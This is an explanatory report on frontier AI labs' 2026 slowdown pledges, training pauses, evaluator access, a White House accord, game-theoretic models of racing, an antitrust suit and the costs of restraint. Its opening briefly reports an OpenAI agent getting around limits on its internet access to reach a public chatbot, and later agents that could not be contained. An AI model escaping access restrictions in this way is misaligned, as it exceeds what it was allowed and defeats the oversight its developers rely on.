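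In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after more incidents, including one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, it was still unclear at the end of November whether this pause had ended.

In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the autumn, however, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, CEO Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its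 security was still inadequate. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can hardly check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company did mention the delay in its October prospectus, which is some indirect evidence because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

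### Matching pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September Amodei proposed that laboratories give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their definite promises were much smaller. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give evaluators the same access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but then said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Hassabis linked Amodei's essay to his own proposal for a body that would test models before release.

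In October, Anthropic acted on its pledge by giving laptops, office space and access to internal tools to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's. Zvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised.

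On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. They agreed to strengthen internal controls and use outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary, and none of its reported terms limits how fast they train models.

| Act | Who was bound | For how long | Who could check | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August slowdown | OpenAI | Two weeks for some training, longer for its largest run | OpenAI | OpenAI's own decision |
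| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Until OpenAI trusts its safeguards | OpenAI | Unclear whether it has ended |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and METR as far as its access goes | Due to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied |
| Evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | No end date | METR at Anthropic, with redactions | Nothing so far |
| White House accord | Six companies | No reported end date | Outside auditors | Nothing so far |

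The pauses slowed some work, but each bound only the company that announced it. The accord has the most parties and doesn't require any of them to slow down.

### Two games with one different number

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to hold back their next model for three months. The numbers show how good each result is for them, counting both profit and safety, with A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
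|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| **A races** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here x is the value of racing while the other company waits. If x is 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. If x is 2, perhaps because a rushed model could badly damage the company that built it, this is an assurance game. A then prefers to hold back if it is sure that B will too.

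Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B holds back. Holding back is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth xp + (1 − p). When x is 2, A should hold back if p is more than 1/2. When x is 4, racing is worth 3p + 1, which is always 1 more than holding back.

Outside evaluators can therefore solve an assurance game by showing each company what the other is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if an evaluator proved that B was waiting. A penalty of 2 for racing would make waiting the better choice for A whatever B did, but only someone with authority over both companies could impose it.

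Assurance is harder with more companies. If A has four rivals, one rival racing might damage A's position as much as all four racing. In that case, if the rivals decide independently, each must be about 84% likely to hold back for there to be a 1/2 chance that all four do.

### Which game fits the record

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the dilemma by saying that any laboratory would lose too much by holding back alone. But that is true of both games, since a company that holds back alone gets 0 in each. Anthropic's change of policy in February fits both games for the same reason. To tell the games apart, we need to know what a company does when it believes its rival is holding back.

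According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said in an essay on 30 November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company in an assurance game would have this worry, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also benefit from persuading its rivals to accept shared standards. Executives' public statements therefore can't establish which game the companies are in.

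The companies' actions are slightly more informative. By late October, only weeks into OpenAI's pause, Anthropic had decided to delay its own training when it could have tried to pull further ahead. That fits an assurance game. But Anthropic was still competing for customers, releasing new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. It may also have delayed training only to protect its weights from theft.

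Neither game explains why OpenAI paused without a promise from anyone. The simplest explanation is that running agents it couldn't contain was bad for OpenAI itself, so stopping made sense whatever Anthropic did. Short pauses after an accident are therefore weak evidence that companies can hold back when only outsiders are at risk.

On balance, an assurance game fits the delays of a few weeks better. A longer pause could be different, because a company that raced for a year could take far more customers than one that raced for six weeks. That would raise x, and the same two companies could then face a prisoner's dilemma.

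Even in an assurance game, companies need a way to compare themselves. OpenAI has proposed basing shared limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Webtekno, Pachocki accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

### Competition law

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs say the alleged agreement reduces the value of what subscribers pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, and they accept that companies may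 ask the government for rules or an exemption.

Good intentions do not reliably protect agreements between competitors from competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Authorities also have good reason to distrust such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

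The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and it isn't clear that executives make one by praising an essay on social media. The evaluator pledges look safer than a joint speed limit because they don't restrict what anyone sells. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories, or at least permit them. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption to start showing that their work is safe (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

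The law therefore favours restraint by one company at a time, the kind that competition makes hardest to sustain. A government could remove the conflict by setting the limit itself, since companies don't need to agree with one another to obey a law.

### Whether a slowdown serves the leaders

Critics suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The French company Mistral said some incumbents were pushing for regulation "designed to favour them over competitors" (The Indian Express, *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*). The state newspaper China Daily called the proposed arrangement a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei's plan does treat China differently, since he wants to keep export controls on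 chips while seeking an agreement with Beijing.

Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, replies that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so he didn't invent the argument to protect a lead. Defenders also point out that laws in California and New York impose some duties only on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups say these thresholds don't spare them the burden, as an article in Lawfare acknowledges.

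A joint limit on the pace of AI development deserves more suspicion than a delay by one company. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, whereas a leader that delays alone gives the others time to catch up. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and a rule that benefits Anthropic might also make people safer. Whether a rule benefits Anthropic and whether it makes people safer both depend on its terms, which is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write it.

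Other critics think the companies are offering far too little. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to driving through fog near a cliff at 85 km/h instead of 90. He supposes that it might take six more generations of models to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, while the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require would add between 360 and 540 days.

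### What restraint costs

OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position but hasn't published a figure. Amodei has been slightly more specific about Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. He wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches. Both companies have a reason to make their sacrifices sound large.

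Investors don't seem to have worried much about the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning Amodei announced it, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day and the prospectus had already mentioned a delay. But open models trail closed ones by four months, and six weeks is about a third of that, so repeated delays could use up a lead quickly if others kept working.

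Amodei said the delay also let Anthropic move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. But customers have to wait longer for a better model, which might matter little to someone who uses it to write emails but more to a medical researcher.

A long pause would probably cost more per week than a short one. A customer may put up with an older model for six weeks, but one who spends a year building software around a rival's model is much less likely to come back.
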